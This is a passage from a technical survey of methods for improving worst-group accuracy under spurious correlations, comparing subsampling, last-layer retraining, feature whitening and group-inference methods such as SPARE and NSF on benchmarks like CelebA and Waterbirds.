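where $n_{\min}$ is the number of rare examples. The number of common ones does not appear. With unlimited common examples, a learner would know exactly how densely that class fills every part of the range, but it would still be unsure where the rare class is denser.

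Subsampling is optimal in the sense that a simple method using it comes within a constant factor of this limit. The method subsamples the common class, divides the range into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins and predicts the more frequent label in each. However, the result describes how error changes with the number of rare examples but gives little information about how large the error is. With 1,387 rare examples, the lower bound is only 0.015 percentage points.

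When two groups share the same link between features and label, the result that subsampling is optimal needs a further condition. Let $\tau$ be the overlap between the groups' feature distributions, from 0 (disjoint) to 1 (identical), and $\rho$ the number of majority examples per minority example. Subsampling is optimal up to a constant if $\tau$ is much smaller than $1/\rho$. Otherwise, the upper bound on its error exceeds the lower bound by a factor proportional to $(\rho\tau+2)^{1/3}$. With 50 majority examples per minority example, this expression is 1.3 at zero overlap and 3 at an overlap of one half, so methods that make better use of the majority data might improve on subsampling.

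In photographs, the overlap between groups is probably close to zero, because hardly any picture could equally well show a blond man or a blond woman. Such low overlap favours subsampling in the proof's worst case, where the majority provides almost no information about the minority. CelebA is different because blond hair looks much the same on women and men, so a method can learn about one from the other. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that a method has to exploit such structure to beat subsampling.

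Another test of the prediction started with 2,500 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures from CIFAR-10 and used two kinds of weighted loss. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on balanced test data by about six points. Adding only cats did little and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio was less than two points better than adding only dogs. The results agree with the theory, although the experiment involved a rare class and no spurious attribute.

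### The costs

In 2023 Deng, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, ran ERM, subsampling and group DRO alongside a method of their own, progressive data expansion (PDE). They report accuracy on the worst group and on average:

| Method | CelebA, worst / average | Waterbirds, worst / average | CivilComments, worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
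| ERM | 45.0% / 94.8% | 70.0% / 97.1% | 58.2% / 92.2% |
| Subsampling | 86.1% / 91.3% | 86.9% / 89.2% | 64.7% / 83.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% / 92.9% | 86.7% / 93.2% | 69.4% / 89.6% |
| PDE | 91.0% / 92.0% | 90.3% / 92.4% | 71.5% / 86.3% |

Subsampling lowers average accuracy on all three datasets, partly because it discards data and partly because it balances the groups. When half the people in the training data are blond, the classifier labels more non-blond people as blond, so any method that balances the groups loses some average accuracy. Group DRO keeps all the data, so the drop in its accuracy from ERM is a rough estimate of this loss. On CelebA that drop is 1.9 points, and subsampling loses a further 1.6. On Waterbirds, where only 224 pictures remain after subsampling, subsampling is four points below group DRO.

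Subsampling can look like a poor tradeoff when measured by the number of people misclassified. In the 2020 experiments, the average error of large CelebA networks was 6.5 points higher with subsampling than with ERM. The subsampled networks made about 1,300 more mistakes on the test set, but classified at least 63 more blond men correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for.

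The result also depends on which examples are kept. Two subsamples of CelebA share all their blond men but only about 2% of their non-blond women. On CivilComments, subsampling's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across Deng and colleagues' runs, compared with 0.9 for group DRO. Using the same dataset's coarse groups, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found a spread of only 1.4 points for subsampling. A developer who subsamples should at least repeat the draw a few times.

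Subsampling is riskiest when the smallest group has only a few examples. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) illustrates why with a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the class. With one positive example and one negative, the feature has a one in two chance of separating them. With one positive and ten negatives, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. Surplus majority examples therefore help rule out accidental patterns, though each additional one helps less.

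*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests roughly how many examples are enough for discarding data to stop mattering. Probes are small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activations. With one to ten positive examples, the best probes did better when trained on imbalanced data than on a balanced subset. Their AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, was about 0.05 higher on two datasets. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage was below 0.01. The 56 waterbirds on land fall in the second range, but a probe is far simpler than a ResNet, so the same threshold may not apply.

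Equalising group sizes helps only if the developer has defined the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested different groupings on four datasets, including CelebA, and found that balanced resampling raised worst-group accuracy with some groupings and lowered it with others.

### Getting the discarded data back

The simplest way to waste less data is to delete fewer examples and leave the groups unequal. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that some clearly unequal mixtures do about as well as equal groups. In the experiments of *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), however, worst-group accuracy closely followed the ratio of minority to majority examples.

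PDE first trains the network on a balanced subsample, a stage called the warm-up. The developer then lowers the learning rate and adds back discarded examples a few at a time, ten per step on Waterbirds, training the network further after each addition. The final model is the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

On CelebA, PDE reached 91.0% on the worst group, 4.9 points above subsampling. The network already scored 87.8% after the warm-up, which is itself just subsampling, so part of that lead came before the expansion. The expansion added 3.2 points, or about six more men classified correctly. It added 4.3 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on CivilComments, so the gains are small but consistent.

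Adding the data slowly improves worst-group accuracy. On synthetic data, Deng and colleagues reached 93.0% with gradual expansion and 74.2% when they added everything at once after the warm-up. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.1% when they added 50 pictures at a time instead of 10, and from 90.3% to 85.4% when they kept the original learning rate.

They attribute the benefit to momentum, a running average of past gradients that the optimiser adds to each step. The warm-up fills this average with gradients towards the core feature, which should keep the network learning that feature. When they reset the momentum before the expansion, accuracy on Waterbirds dropped quickly, but on the synthetic data it fell by only half a point. Momentum is also short-lived, since with a typical coefficient of 0.9, a gradient loses more than 99% of its initial weight within 50 steps. It probably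 matters just as much that a network which already recognises birds by shape has little loss on new majority pictures, so training on them does little to make it rely on the background.

PDE may also recover less data than its description suggests. Deng and colleagues got their best Waterbirds model after training on about 43,000 pictures, counting repeats. If the network trained for at least one pass after each addition of ten pictures, it could have received at most about 70 additions, and roughly four fifths of the training set would never have been used. The method also requires tuning the length of the warm-up and the number and size of the additions.

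Under-bagging is another way to use the majority data. The developer draws many balanced subsamples, trains a model on each and averages their predictions. Takahashi (2024), in *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, used a non-rigorous method from statistical physics to calculate how well this works for linear classifiers with a rare and a common class. Under-bagging improved as the common class grew, even when the rare class stayed the same size, and the improvement was largest when the rare class was small. A model trained on a single balanced subsample gained almost nothing from the extra data.

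Covering all of CelebA's non-blond women would take at least 52 subsamples, which together would contain 1.8 times as many pictures as the full training set. Each would include the same 1,387 blond men, so averaging across subsamples cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few. Takahashi also found that a weighted loss on the full data did almost as well if the weights and the L2 penalty were well tuned. With the default weights in widely used software, performance worsened quickly as the common class grew.

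Recent methods often use the full dataset to learn features and balance the data only for the final classifier. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on the full dataset with ERM, freezes it, and replaces its last layer with an ensemble of classifiers that compare an image's features with learned typical examples of each class. Each classifier trains on a different balanced subset of held-out data, with a penalty that discourages it from duplicating the others. The paper reports that the ensemble often beat earlier methods on nine datasets. The subsets can be balanced by group if group labels exist, but balancing by class also works.

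Discarding data to make the groups equal in size while the network learns its features may not help in every kind of training. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) tested this in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from pictures without labels, and found no consistent gain in worst-group accuracy.

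## Balancing with few or no group labels

To balance CelebA by group, a developer has to know which training pictures show men. CelebA includes that label, but most datasets have no such labels. Adding them costs money, and LaBonte and colleagues also mention privacy and fairness as obstacles. A company may not want to record its users' gender or religion, for instance. Sometimes nobody knows which attribute to label until somebody discovers the problem. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites medical classifiers that inferred disease from devices visible in the image.

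A developer with few or no group labels can balance the classes, since every classification dataset has class labels. If a few group labels are available, the developer can use them to retrain only the last layer. Without any, the developer can try to infer the groups from the network's behaviour.

### Balancing the classes

LaBonte and colleagues compared class-balanced subsampling with two forms of reweighting. Upsampling draws from each class equally often, and upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 5.7 in CelebA.

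Class-balanced subsampling has very different effects on the groups in the two image datasets:

| Group | Full training set | After class-balanced subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, non-blond women | 71,629 (44.0%) | 12,550 (25.9%) |
| CelebA, non-blond men | 66,874 (41.1%) | 11,717 (24.1%) |
| CelebA, blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 22,880 (47.1%) |
| CelebA, blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |
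| Waterbirds, landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 1,057 (47.5%) |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 1,057 (47.5%) |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 56 (2.5%) |

Class-balanced subsampling keeps all the pictures of blond men in CelebA and more than triples their share of the data. In Waterbirds, it removes 128 of the 184 pictures of landbirds on water, and the background still matches the bird 95% of the time. This explains why subsampling helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments. They conclude that it is risky when the larger class contains a small minority group, which refines Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' earlier advice against class-balanced subsampling in general.

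Even on CelebA, balancing the classes leaves the correlation between hair colour and gender intact. It only lowers the likelihood ratio that the evidence from the hair must reach before the best classifier predicts "blond", from 48 to 8.4 for a man and from 3.1 to 0.55 for a woman.

Class balancing improves accuracy on blond men by making the classifier more likely to answer "blond", but it also makes gender a more useful shortcut. In the full training set, predicting from gender alone is no more accurate than giving a constant answer. In the class-balanced set, calling every woman blond and every man not blond is right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant answer. By the idealised calculation from the section on memorising, using gender now reduces the memorising a model must do by 23%, up from 9% in the full set.

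#### Collapse over long training

When LaBonte and colleagues trained models on CelebA and CivilComments for a long time with upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed and ended no higher than without balancing. On CelebA, the collapse occurred in all three architectures they tried: ConvNeXt-V2, Swin Transformer and ResNet.

They suspect that the network overfits the minority group within the smaller class. If an epoch consists of 162,770 draws, upsampling shows the network each blond man about 67 times in their 20 epochs, and each non-blond person about 12 times. Upweighting should lead to the same outcome, because loss weights gradually lose their effect in a network that fits every example. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, but a developer without group labels cannot see when worst-group accuracy starts to fall.

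Worst-group accuracy can collapse even when training is balanced by group. In an appendix to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, John Hill and colleagues upsampled and upweighted the groups while fine-tuning pretrained ResNet50 and BERT models. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply on CelebA and CivilComments, but not when they subsampled the groups. The reweighting failure that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 therefore also occurs in pretrained networks, although this experiment used only one size of each model.

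#### Discarding some data and upsampling the rest

LaBonte and colleagues' mixture method discards examples of the larger class until the two classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then draws from both equally often. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 ratio keeps 2,226 landbirds, about 111 of them on water. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with this ratio, compared with 79.9% for upsampling. On CivilComments, a 3:1 ratio was best, at 77.6%. On CelebA, the mixture greatly reduced the collapse, but plain subsampling did better, at 74.1%.

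Discarding examples gave higher accuracy than keeping the full dataset and changing only how often each class was sampled, with the larger class still appearing twice as often as the smaller one.

Choosing between the methods by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels, led to the same choice as using group labels on all three datasets. Class balancing is therefore one of the few remedies here that need no group labels before testing.

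Even when classes are balanced, a network's features can differ between groups. LaBonte and colleagues measured how much each group's final features vary along their dominant direction. Within each class, the minority group's features varied more than the majority's, except in one run on CelebA. In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the largest difference in variation also had the largest accuracy gap between groups. This is expected on CelebA, where only the blond class contains a rare group.

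### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which leaves most of the network as ordinary training produced it:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, a linear classifier that works on the features the other layers compute.
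3. Draw equally many examples of each group from held-out data with group labels.
4. Replace the last layer with a new one fitted to this balanced set.

CelebA's validation set has 182 pictures of blond men, so a balanced set drawn from it has 728 pictures, 182 from each of the four groups. Holstege and colleagues reran the method in 2026 by drawing ten such sets and averaging the ten classifiers, all of which depend on the same 182 pictures of blond men.

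Subsampling the validation set also takes fewer gender labels than subsampling the training set in the same way, about 3,400 compared with about 27,000. Somebody has to check only the 3,056 blond people in the validation set to find the blond men, plus a few hundred others to fill the non-blond groups.

Li and colleagues list these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
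| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On CelebA, DFR classifies one blond man fewer correctly than group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example.

These scores are also evidence about what ERM learns. The ERM network misclassified about 95 of the 180 blond men, while a new linear last layer fitted to a few hundred pictures misclassified about 21. The new layer can only combine features that the frozen layers already compute, so those features must have separated blond from non-blond men quite well, and the original last layer used them poorly. Vasudeva and colleagues' vehicle-recognition network, described earlier, behaved in the same way.

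The origin of the features is less clear, because these networks started from ImageNet weights and some of what DFR recovers may predate the training on CelebA. Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theory of why ERM learns both the core feature and the spurious one, although the approach depends on ERM learning the core feature.

Using held-out data also matters. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reports that DFR scored 80.1% on CelebA when the last layer was refitted to balanced *training* data. That is about eight points below the usual version, which uses held-out data, even though the training set has more than seven times as many blond men as the held-out set. Memorisation is a likely reason. If the network has already fitted those men through details of their pictures, their features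 are a poor guide to how it will represent new blond men.

### Why retraining the last layer helps

LaBonte and others found in 2023 that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the groups in the held-out data were as unequal in size as those in the training data. They called this a "free lunch". In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested two explanations for the improvement.

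The first involves neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point late in training. That point would lie near the majority group, so the last layer would learn a boundary suited to the majority. Features of held-out examples do not collapse this way, so gradient descent on them might approach a maximum-margin classifier that treats the groups more evenly.

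Their measurements did not support this. They measured the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the distance between classes. After an initial drop, this ratio levelled off on all four datasets, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. It was also similar for training and held-out examples. The retrained last layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was only weakly related to its test accuracy, with correlations of at most 0.53. This last test is the least convincing because it used three runs per dataset and excluded misclassified examples from the margin calculation.

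The second explanation is that the held-out data were better balanced. To test this, Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the training set and the held-out set, using five values from 0.05 to 1, while keeping the amount of data and the class balance fixed. They compared each retrained network with an ERM network trained on all the data, including the held-out part.

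Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. A last layer retrained at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.74 on CelebA, where it was 0.35 in one setting. The balance of the held-out set therefore explains the hair-colour results on CelebA less completely.

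They then returned to the standard datasets, where retraining on held-out data with the original proportions and no class balancing never clearly beat ERM. They traced the "free lunch" to two details of the 2023 experiments. On CelebA and CivilComments, the networks had trained with class-balanced upsampling for long enough to lose accuracy on the worst group, so there was a lot to improve. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where the groups are closer in size.

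Retraining the last layer can undo this damage. ERM with upweighted classes did very badly on CelebA, but refitting its last layer on class-balanced data brought it to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network. The collapse from long training therefore seems to happen largely in the last layer and to leave the features usable.

How the data is balanced matters even when training only a single linear layer. On CelebA, DFR with group-balanced subsampling beat versions that upsampled or upweighted the groups, regardless of how the network was first trained. Hill and colleagues think DFR probably sets the upper limit for last-layer methods without group labels, since those methods can only approximate its balance.

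### Whitening the features

Holstege and colleagues' whitening, from September 2026, changes the features instead of the balance. It addresses the advantage that large-variance features have under a minimum-norm solution or an L2 penalty. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along direction $k$, and $v_k$ the change in the model's score when an input moves one standard deviation along that direction. The squared norm of the weights is then

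$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Relying on a high-variance direction therefore adds less to the norm than relying on a low-variance one. Whitening removes this difference by setting every $\lambda_k$ to 1.

They prove how much this helps in a synthetic dataset like the one Sagawa and colleagues used, with more noise features than examples. In one of their settings, the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of examples. For these values, the theorem's limits are 0.97 for the core feature's contribution to a typical example's score and 0.02 for the spurious feature's. The result does not depend on the spurious feature's scale.

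Whitening is unreliable when there are about as many noise features as examples. Some directions then have almost no measured variance, and dividing by it inflates them enough for the classifier to memorise training examples with them. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the variance estimates before whitening.

The main experiment used a class-balanced linear classifier fitted to features from networks trained with ERM, with the L2 penalty chosen by class-balanced accuracy. Neither step used group labels. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds. It also gave a statistically significant gain on CelebA but not on MultiNLI, where the negation words may not be an especially simple feature.

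Adding whitening to DFR helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Holstege and colleagues suggest that on those two, DFR had already moved the classifier away from high-variance features. The amount of data may also partly explain the difference. Their version of Waterbirds keeps the spurious correlation in the validation set, which contains only 13 waterbirds on land. Each group-balanced set therefore had only 52 pictures for fitting a classifier on 2,048 features. With so little data, the choice among possible solutions matters a great deal.

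### Guessing the groups from mistakes

Group-inference methods use a network's behaviour to estimate which examples belong to a minority group. *Just Train Twice* trains one network briefly, then trains a second on a dataset that repeats the examples the first misclassified many times. If the first network relies on gender to predict hair colour, its errors should include many blond men.

The first network's errors will also include many examples from outside the minority group. Suppose it recognises 80% of the blond women in CelebA's training set and 40% of the blond men. It then misses 4,576 women and 832 men. Repeating these pictures raises the share of men among the blond examples, but much of the effect is the same as class balancing. The errors will also include mislabelled pictures, so the second network will train repeatedly on wrong labels.

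Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Shikai Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the sharp division into right and wrong with a smooth weight. It freezes an ERM network and retrains the last layer on held-out data in which example $i$ has the weight

$$\omega_i \propto \frac{e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{n_{y_i}}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network assigned to the correct label, $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples with that label, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method upweights poorly predicted examples. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the original one.

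With $\gamma = 0$, AFR is class-balanced retraining. With larger values, it balances the groups to the extent that the network assigns lower probabilities to the correct labels of minority examples. CelebA's validation set has 15.8 blond women for every blond man. With $\gamma=4$, the weights would balance these two groups if the network gave each blond man's correct label a probability 0.69 lower than each blond woman's. A smaller gap would leave the women with more total weight. Hill and colleagues attribute AFR's success mainly to this implicit balancing.

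### Clustering the outputs early in training

Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, infers groups much earlier, after training a network for only an epoch or two. It divides each class into clusters according to the network's outputs, then trains again while sampling more often from the smaller clusters. Each example starts with a weight of one divided by its cluster's size. The weights are then raised to a power that depends on how well separated the clusters are, which makes them more or less extreme.

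The method relies on the early order of learning. Yang and colleagues prove that, in the first steps of training a two-layer network, an attribute value $s$ pushes the output towards class $c$ roughly in proportion to

$$\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

where $\|v_s\|$ is the strength of the feature, $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with that attribute value in class $c$ and in the other class, and $n$ is the size of the dataset. With a strong enough correlation, majority and minority examples of the same class soon receive clearly different outputs.

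By this formula, the groups should be much easier to separate in Waterbirds than in CelebA. In Waterbirds, when $c$ is "landbird", the fraction is 0.72 for land backgrounds and −0.18 for water backgrounds, a gap of 0.90. In CelebA, when $c$ is "not blond", it is 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women, a gap of 0.10. Gender would have to be a far stronger feature than the background to produce the same separation.

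SPARE nevertheless reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for *Just Train Twice*. The CelebA clusters may partly follow something other than gender, such as how clearly blond the hair looks, which would also direct more training towards images of blond people that are hard to classify.

Better guesses about group membership account for only part of SPARE's improvement on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues gave SPARE's clusters to the second stage of *Just Train Twice*, which reached 86.2%, and to Group DRO, which reached 87.6%. The other 4 to 5 points came from SPARE's sampling method.

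The timing of the clustering matters. GEORGE, an older method, clusters the features of a fully trained network and reached only 54.9% on CelebA, compared with 47.7% for ERM. By the end of training, a network may also have fitted most of the blond men in the training data, which would shrink the difference that SPARE uses.

### Measuring distance from the class average

NSF (Li and colleagues, December 2025) uses the features of a trained ERM network without retraining its earlier layers. It averages the features for each class and treats an example as a minority example if its features are closer to the other class's average than to its own class's average. This amounts to collecting the mistakes of a very simple classifier, so the idea is similar to *Just Train Twice*.

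NSF then averages the centres of the guessed majority and minority groups with equal weight to estimate where the class centre would be if the groups were the same size. It learns to rescale each feature so that examples move towards these corrected centres. This shrinks features that differ between the two guessed groups. NSF then trains a new classifier on the rescaled features, sampling equally from both groups. All this takes a few seconds once the features are available.

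In a simple model with one core and one spurious feature, Li and colleagues prove that the guess is correct if $B^2(2\rho-1) > 1$, where $B$ is the size of the spurious feature relative to the core feature and $\rho$ is the share of examples in which the attribute agrees with the label. The spurious feature must be about 5% larger than the core feature at $\rho=0.95$, and about 41% larger at $\rho=0.75$. If it is smaller, minority examples stay closer to their own class's average and NSF does not find them.

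NSF reached 84.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, averaged over ten runs, which means it classified about 152 of the 180 blond men correctly. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy to 70.2%, from 31.2% with ERM. *Just Train Twice* reached 60.4% on the same dataset, and group DRO reached 74.5%.

Li and colleagues' broader claims need more caution. NSF's average over the four standard datasets, 82.0%, matches that of group DRO, but only because of CivilComments, where NSF scored 79.5% and group DRO 69.9%. Published scores for that dataset are not all based on the same groups, since some studies merge the identities into one attribute and others keep them separate. On the remaining three datasets, group DRO averages 86.0% and NSF 82.8%. Li and colleagues also present heat maps for CelebA that highlight the face instead of the hair after correction. That would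 be an improvement for a gender classifier, but not for one that should identify hair colour, which needs to rely on the hair.

### When the spurious feature is slow to learn

Most of these methods assume that the network learns the spurious attribute quickly and the core feature later. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset to test what happens when this difference in timing is smaller. The task is to sort photographs into four kinds of place, such as recreational or residential, and the spurious attribute is an object added to the photograph. In 98.5% of the training photographs, the object matches the place.

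In the fast version, the matching object for recreational places is always a golf ball, and each of the other kinds of place likewise has a single matching object. In the slow version, the match for recreational places can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, and the other kinds of place also have three matching objects each. The network takes longer to learn such a varied category, though it still learns it before the places themselves. These are the worst-group accuracies:

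| Method | Uses group labels to fit the model | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| *Just Train Twice* | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| DFR | Held-out data only | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow attribute is less harmful under ERM, and group balancing also works better with it. *Just Train Twice* and SPARE do worse because the early network already uses the places to some extent, so its errors and outputs identify the minority less clearly. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that these methods assign more minority examples to the majority with the slow attribute. SPARE's formula also suggests this. If the three balls act as separate features, each is supported by only a third of the examples and pushes the output a third as strongly.

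Each group has about 250 test pictures, so SPARE's four-point loss could be due to chance, but *Just Train Twice* lost nearly eight points. EIIL was unaffected. It searches for the two-way split of the data across which a first network's predictions are least consistent, then applies group DRO to the two parts.

Datasets with several spurious attributes cause a different problem. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object can be misleading. When *Just Train Twice* guessed which examples were in the minority after one epoch, accuracy dropped by 8.1 points on pictures with a misleading background and 13.3 on those with a misleading object. After two epochs, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3, so reducing the object shortcut had strengthened the background one. Yang and colleagues explain that the method finds too few minority examples and has to give them so much weight that any other correlation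 among them becomes important.

They report that SPARE avoids this, but their numbers for it are inconsistent. One table gives a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% and an average of 96.6%, a gap of 19.7 points, while another lists the largest gap as 8.9 points. SPARE is well ahead of *Just Train Twice* on either figure.

### Group labels for tuning

A method that guesses the training groups may still need real group labels to choose its settings. According to Yang and colleagues, *Just Train Twice* uses a group-labelled validation set to decide both when to collect the errors and how to train afterwards. In their version of AFR, Holstege and colleagues choose $\gamma$ and the penalty by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The SPARE paper chose the method's epoch on the benchmarks by comparing its clusters with the validation groups. Li and colleagues' table of results wrongly lists *Just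 Train Twice* and AFR as needing no group labels for validation.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Nowhere, according to its developers | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Tuning | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| AFR | Tuning | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| SPARE | Choice of epoch | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| DFR | Fitting the last layer, tuning | 88.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | Whole training set, tuning | 88.9% | 91.4% |

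The SPARE figures are Yang and colleagues' own, and the others are from Li and colleagues. SPARE's lead over group DRO on CelebA amounts to only two or three more men classified correctly. Joshi and colleagues, some of whom also developed SPARE, later reported 86.5% for SPARE on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs.

Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models and found that a poor choice of hyperparameters, even from carefully selected ranges, could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points. When they tuned ERM on group-labelled data too, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 78.7%, within three points of *Just Train Twice* and about level with EIIL, at 78.9%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had earlier found that *Just Train Twice* did worse than ERM on CelebA after equal tuning. Part of the improvement usually credited to guessing the groups therefore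 comes from the labels used in tuning.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that a developer who has such labels check how well each set of guessed groups matches the labelled ones, instead of training a second network for every candidate setting. This reduces the compute needed for the search by a factor of about 100.

Some recent methods explicitly rely on labelled validation data. One of them, ProME (Wang et al., August 2026), splits the training set in half according to how clearly the network assigns each example to its class. It then penalises the network for relying on patterns that differ between the halves. The halves do not need to match the real groups, as long as the spurious correlation is weaker in one than in the other.

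ProME saves versions of the network throughout training, fits a new last layer to each one using group-balanced validation data, and then compares them. Ordinary selection would discard a version whose original last layer does badly on the worst group, even though that version may have the best features. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% over their benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels.

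SPARE can also run without any group labels. Yang and colleagues applied it to nine broad categories of ImageNet pictures and inspected the clusters from a few early epochs by eye. They noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified frogs on leaves. SPARE raised accuracy on the affected frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the percentages they list for this group are consistent with a total of 26 pictures, so the gain would be three pictures.

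To measure that gain, they had to label the backgrounds of the frog and insect pictures themselves. Any developer who wants to know whether one of these methods has worked also has to label some pictures, but may not need many. About 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so checking about 1,750 pictures of blond people would yield about 100 men, which is enough to measure an accuracy of 85% with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

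## When equal groups are not the best target

Most balancing methods aim for groups of equal size, or for weights that have the same effect. When the smallest group is tiny, the developer has to discard most of the other data or collect many more rare examples to make the groups equal. Pan and colleagues examined whether other mixtures of the groups work as well.

### Mixtures that nearly tie

In their model, the label $y$ and the attribute $a$ are each 1 or −1. A network represents a picture by core features centred at $y\mu_1$ and spurious features centred at $a\mu_2$, both with normally distributed noise. The separability of each kind of feature, $m_1$ or $m_2$, is the squared distance of its centre from zero, measured in units of the noise. The classifier is the linear rule that is most accurate on the training mixture, given unlimited data. If it gives the spurious features a relative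 weight of $\tau$ and adds a constant $b$, its accuracy on a group is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{(y,a)} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+\tau\,y a\,m_2+y b}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

With $m_1=m_2=2$, close to the values Pan and colleagues estimated for CelebA, equal groups give $\tau=b=0$ and an accuracy of 92.1% on every group. They calculated the adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of the four group accuracies, for 117,649 different mixtures. A tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%.

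In this model, no mixture gives higher adjusted accuracy than equal groups. Adjusted accuracy equals accuracy on a population with equal groups, and the classifier trained on that population is by definition the most accurate one for it. But some very unequal mixtures do just as well. Suppose 45% of the pictures show blond women, 45% non-blond women, 5% blond men and 5% non-blond men. The two hair colours are equally common and gender does not help predict them, so the best classifier for this mixture is the same as for equal groups.

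If some of the correlation remains, the worst group suffers sooner than the average does. These figures follow from the formula when the classes are equally common and the same share of each class follows the correlation:

| Share following the correlation | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 60% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| 75% | 91.1% | 87.1% |
| 95% | 84.1% | 70.9% |

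Moving from 50% to 60% lowers average accuracy by 0.1 points but worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points. The near-ties that Pan and colleagues count are therefore less reassuring for anyone who cares mainly about blond men.

Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on 343 mixtures of each of four datasets, including a 2,000-picture subset of CelebA. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, the best tenth of the mixtures reached adjusted accuracies of 95.9% to 96.6%, against 95.3% for equal groups. Each mixture was run only once, so chance will have raised some of the top scores. When they repeated selected mixtures with three random seeds, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%, so the advantage over equal groups is about one percentage point at most.

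### Which group to add to

A developer who can label another thousand pictures must decide which groups to take them from. Pan and colleagues estimate the separabilities from the four group accuracies of one trial run, then calculate how the predicted adjusted accuracy changes with the share of the positive class and with the share of each class that follows the correlation. The developer adds data that shifts these shares in the direction that raises the predicted accuracy fastest.

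They compared this rule with one that moves towards equal groups, starting from three unequal mixtures. After 15 steps on CelebA, worst-group accuracy from the first mixture was 80.2% with their rule and 69.3% with the balancing rule. The corresponding figures were 64.0% and 51.8% from the second mixture, and 76.9% and 75.5% from the third. Their rule was ahead in all twelve combinations of dataset and starting mixture, and the difference in adjusted accuracy was statistically significant in seven.

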